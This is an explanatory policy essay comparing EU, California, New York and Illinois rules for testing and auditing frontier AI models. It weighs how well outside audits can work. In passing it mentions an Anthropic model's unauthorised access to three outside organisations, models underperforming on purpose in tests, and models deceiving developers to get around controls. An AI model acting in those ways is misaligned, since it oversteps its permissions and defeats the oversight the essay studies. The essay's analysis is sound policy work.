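The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists four risks that every signatory must consider: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. Companies must test a model for each risk before releasing it. Testers must try at least as hard as a real attacker would to draw out the model's full capabilities, and must reduce the risk that it underperforms on purpose. They should have access to a version with the fewest safeguards, and the code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests.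 They must also search for unexpected behaviour without working from a fixed list.

The code lets each company choose its own tests, provided they are "state-of-the-art". Each company also defines its own levels of risk, which must be measurable, and explains which it accepts and why. It may not release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. A company that wanted to release a borderline model could set a high limit for acceptable risk, but would have to justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

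Companies must normally bring in outside evaluators too, with two exceptions. The first applies if a company searches early and finds nobody qualified, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The second applies if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which requires, among other things, that it score no higher on quick benchmarks. Two models could score the same on a saturated benchmark even if one was much more capable. The code partly guards against this by also requiring that the company know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

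The AI Office receives the results in a report that the company can redact only where national security law requires it. The report includes at least five random examples from each relevant test, and the Office can ask for more. Five examples give an idea of what the test was like, but they are poor evidence of how often a model misbehaves. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, there is a 77% chance that none of the five examples will show it.

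Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order companies to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

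In October the Commission disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story, reports that the requests concerned the July break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents.

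The Office may also lack the staff to examine many such reports closely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Three state laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. Each company must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could be dangerous and how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a new model covered by the law, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

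The company has to follow its framework, but the law doesn't require the framework to be strict. Breaking the framework is a violation, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that makes detailed promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones.

CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) records that an earlier version of the California bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped that requirement and, according to a California Legislature analysis, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

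The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that the act requires the same frameworks and release reports as California's law, but no audit. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. A new state office can write further rules, so New York could later ask for more information about tests without passing another law.

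Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties to publish a framework, follow it and issue accurate reports. The auditor must also assess the developer's "internal controls", a term the Act does not define (DLA Piper, 2026).

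The Act does not require the auditor to test a model. This kind of audit is closer to a financial audit than to running Petri. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees it as a shift from making companies describe their processes to making them demonstrate that the processes work. This is better than relying entirely on what a company says about itself, but a developer could still pass the audit and release a dangerous model if its framework allowed the release.

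| | EU code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in 2027, frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Tests of models | Required for each systemic risk | As the company's framework provides | As the company's framework provides | As the company's framework provides |
| Outside check | Evaluators test the model, with two exceptions | None required | None required | Yearly audit of compliance |
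| Who enforces it | AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

(The EU penalties come from the AI Act, not the code itself.)

The state laws also have limits that better auditing would not remove. They define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a company that built an equally capable model with less computing power would not be covered. California requires an official review of this definition every year.

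The definition of a serious incident is narrow as well. Losing control of a model generally counts only if it kills or injures somebody or causes catastrophic harm, such as more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A developer could argue that it does not have to report an event like the July break-in if nobody was hurt and the damage was below that level.

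### The same weaknesses as the card scans?

Illinois's law is the closest comparison to the card scheme because it requires a check by an outside firm. No audit has taken place under it, so any claim about how well these audits will work is a prediction.

Under the Illinois Act, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, as shops did with card scans. The Act forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. These rules prevent a developer from paying extra for a good report. But shops in the card scheme could switch to an easier vendor, and nothing in the Act stops a developer from replacing a strict auditor the next year.

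The market for AI audits is very different, though. Around a hundred approved vendors competed to scan online shops, while the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few organisations can rigorously assess frontier models, so developers may find it hard to shop around at first. But an auditor that offends one large developer could lose much of its potential business, so it may be more afraid of losing a customer than a scanning vendor was.

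Developers can influence an outside review even without paying for it, as OpenAI did by setting the scope of METR's unpaid investigation into the July break-in. Illinois gives auditors stronger access rights, entitling them to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work. The developer may still require them to read the materials on its premises and restrict note-taking or copying. These precautions can be reasonable for trade secrets, but strict limits on notes would make complicated test results hard to check.

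The card scans had a fixed pass mark, even if several vendors ignored it. An Illinois auditor will instead check a company against a framework that the company wrote itself. So two developers could both pass even if one had promised to stop at the first sign of danger and the other only to hold a meeting. Readers of an audit will have to examine the framework as well as the auditor's conclusion.

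The Illinois Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but does not create a body to check that they meet either requirement. The card companies' Council tested vendors before approving them, though this did not prevent lax scans. The EU code lists qualifications for evaluators and requires companies to explain their choice. The Commission can also test models itself, and an EU regulation sets out how it selects independent experts to help.

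A regulator could test evaluators much as Anthropic tested its own audit, by giving them a mix of ordinary models and models with planted misbehaviour. It could count missed faults and false alarms, and change the models regularly so that evaluators couldn't learn the answers. This would suit the evaluators in the EU scheme better than Illinois auditors, who mainly need to recognise when a company has broken its own rules.

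A shop that kept failing its card scan could eventually lose its ability to take cards, but a poor audit in Illinois does not stop a developer from releasing a model. The auditor describes the problems and may recommend improvements, and the attorney general can sue if the company has broken the law or its own framework.

A $1 million penalty under the Illinois rules is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the minimum for the rules to apply. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the $3 million penalty for a later violation is 0.03%. The EU could fine the larger company up to $300 million. Large developers will probably worry more about publicity and lawsuits than about the Illinois penalty.

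The Illinois law's biggest improvement on the card scheme is its publication requirement. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, including the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. Under the card scheme, vendors' terms could prevent customers from even publishing test results. Over several years, outsiders should be able to see which auditors find problems and which never do.

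Redactions could undermine this. A developer may make the redactions it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify them. It sends state officials the redacted version too, so they may be unable to tell whether a redaction hides a bad result. The Act exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from public-records requests, which suggests they might sometimes obtain one, but it gives them no clear right to one. The EU's AI Office is in a much better position because it gets nearly everything.

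### Employees who talk to evaluators

Outside reviewers often depend on employees to explain what the documents leave out. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

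The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

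Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have good reason to control how employees share secrets, and staff can still conclude that talking frankly to an evaluator puts their careers at risk. Public statements are not enough to decide whether the dismissals were justified. But whatever the company intended, evaluators will learn less if employees become more guarded.

The state whistleblower rules offer limited help in this situation. California protects employees responsible for handling serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. These recipients do not include outside evaluators such as METR, though other employment laws may still apply.

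Illinois copied this list but did not add the auditor that its own law requires. An employee who told the auditor but no one on the list that the company had concealed a failed test would apparently not have this particular protection. Adding auditors to the list would be a small change and would make the audits more useful.

### Proposals for better audits

Some researchers want regulators to set standards for the tools, such as the minimum accuracy for automated judges that Brokman and colleagues proposed. Common tests would make it easier to compare developers, and accreditation would exclude incompetent auditors. But the card scheme had common tests and accredited auditors, and it still certified vulnerable shops. Fixed tests of AI models also become saturated, and developers may train their models to do well on them. At present it makes more sense to accredit auditors by checking whether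 they find planted faults, which are changed regularly, than to write particular tests into law.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) puts more emphasis on access. It calls for outside experts to use confidential information to verify developers' claims and assess their systems and practices. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from an audit of limited duration to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could learn from the level how thorough an audit was, which they can't learn from a plain "complied".

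This approach addresses the main weakness of black-box testing. An auditor with deep access could read the worst transcripts, find out how many tests the developer ran before choosing which to report, and check whether staff had dismissed a warning. But the approach requires scarce experts and a lot of trust in their judgement, so it matters more who chooses and pays them.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) focuses on people the developer has not hired. It proposes standard reports for flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes modelled on bug bounties, and a way to share reports with every company a flaw affects. Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. Outside researchers have no contract to lose, so they can report problems that a paid auditor might play down.

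The EU code already contains part of this proposal. Companies must give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's conditions, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 working days. But the company sets the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so the code does not protect everyone who finds a flaw. A wider programme would also need people to check the reports. Reports written with AI can quickly overwhelm a small team, as happened at curl, though large AI developers can afford far more staff.

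In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues (2024) found that companies and researchers used the word for activities with different goals, methods and consequences, and often left the purpose vague. They thought red-teaming could be valuable, but warned that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater".

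"Audit" could become equally vague, since it already covers both searching a model for deception and checking a company's paperwork. Readers could reasonably suspect that audits under the Illinois law were for show if auditors disclosed little about their methods or only repeated what companies had told them. A run of clean reports would be harder to interpret, because developers could be keeping their promises or auditors could be missing violations. Outsiders could learn the most from violations revealed by an employee, an incident or a lawsuit, because they could then check whether the latest audit had found them.
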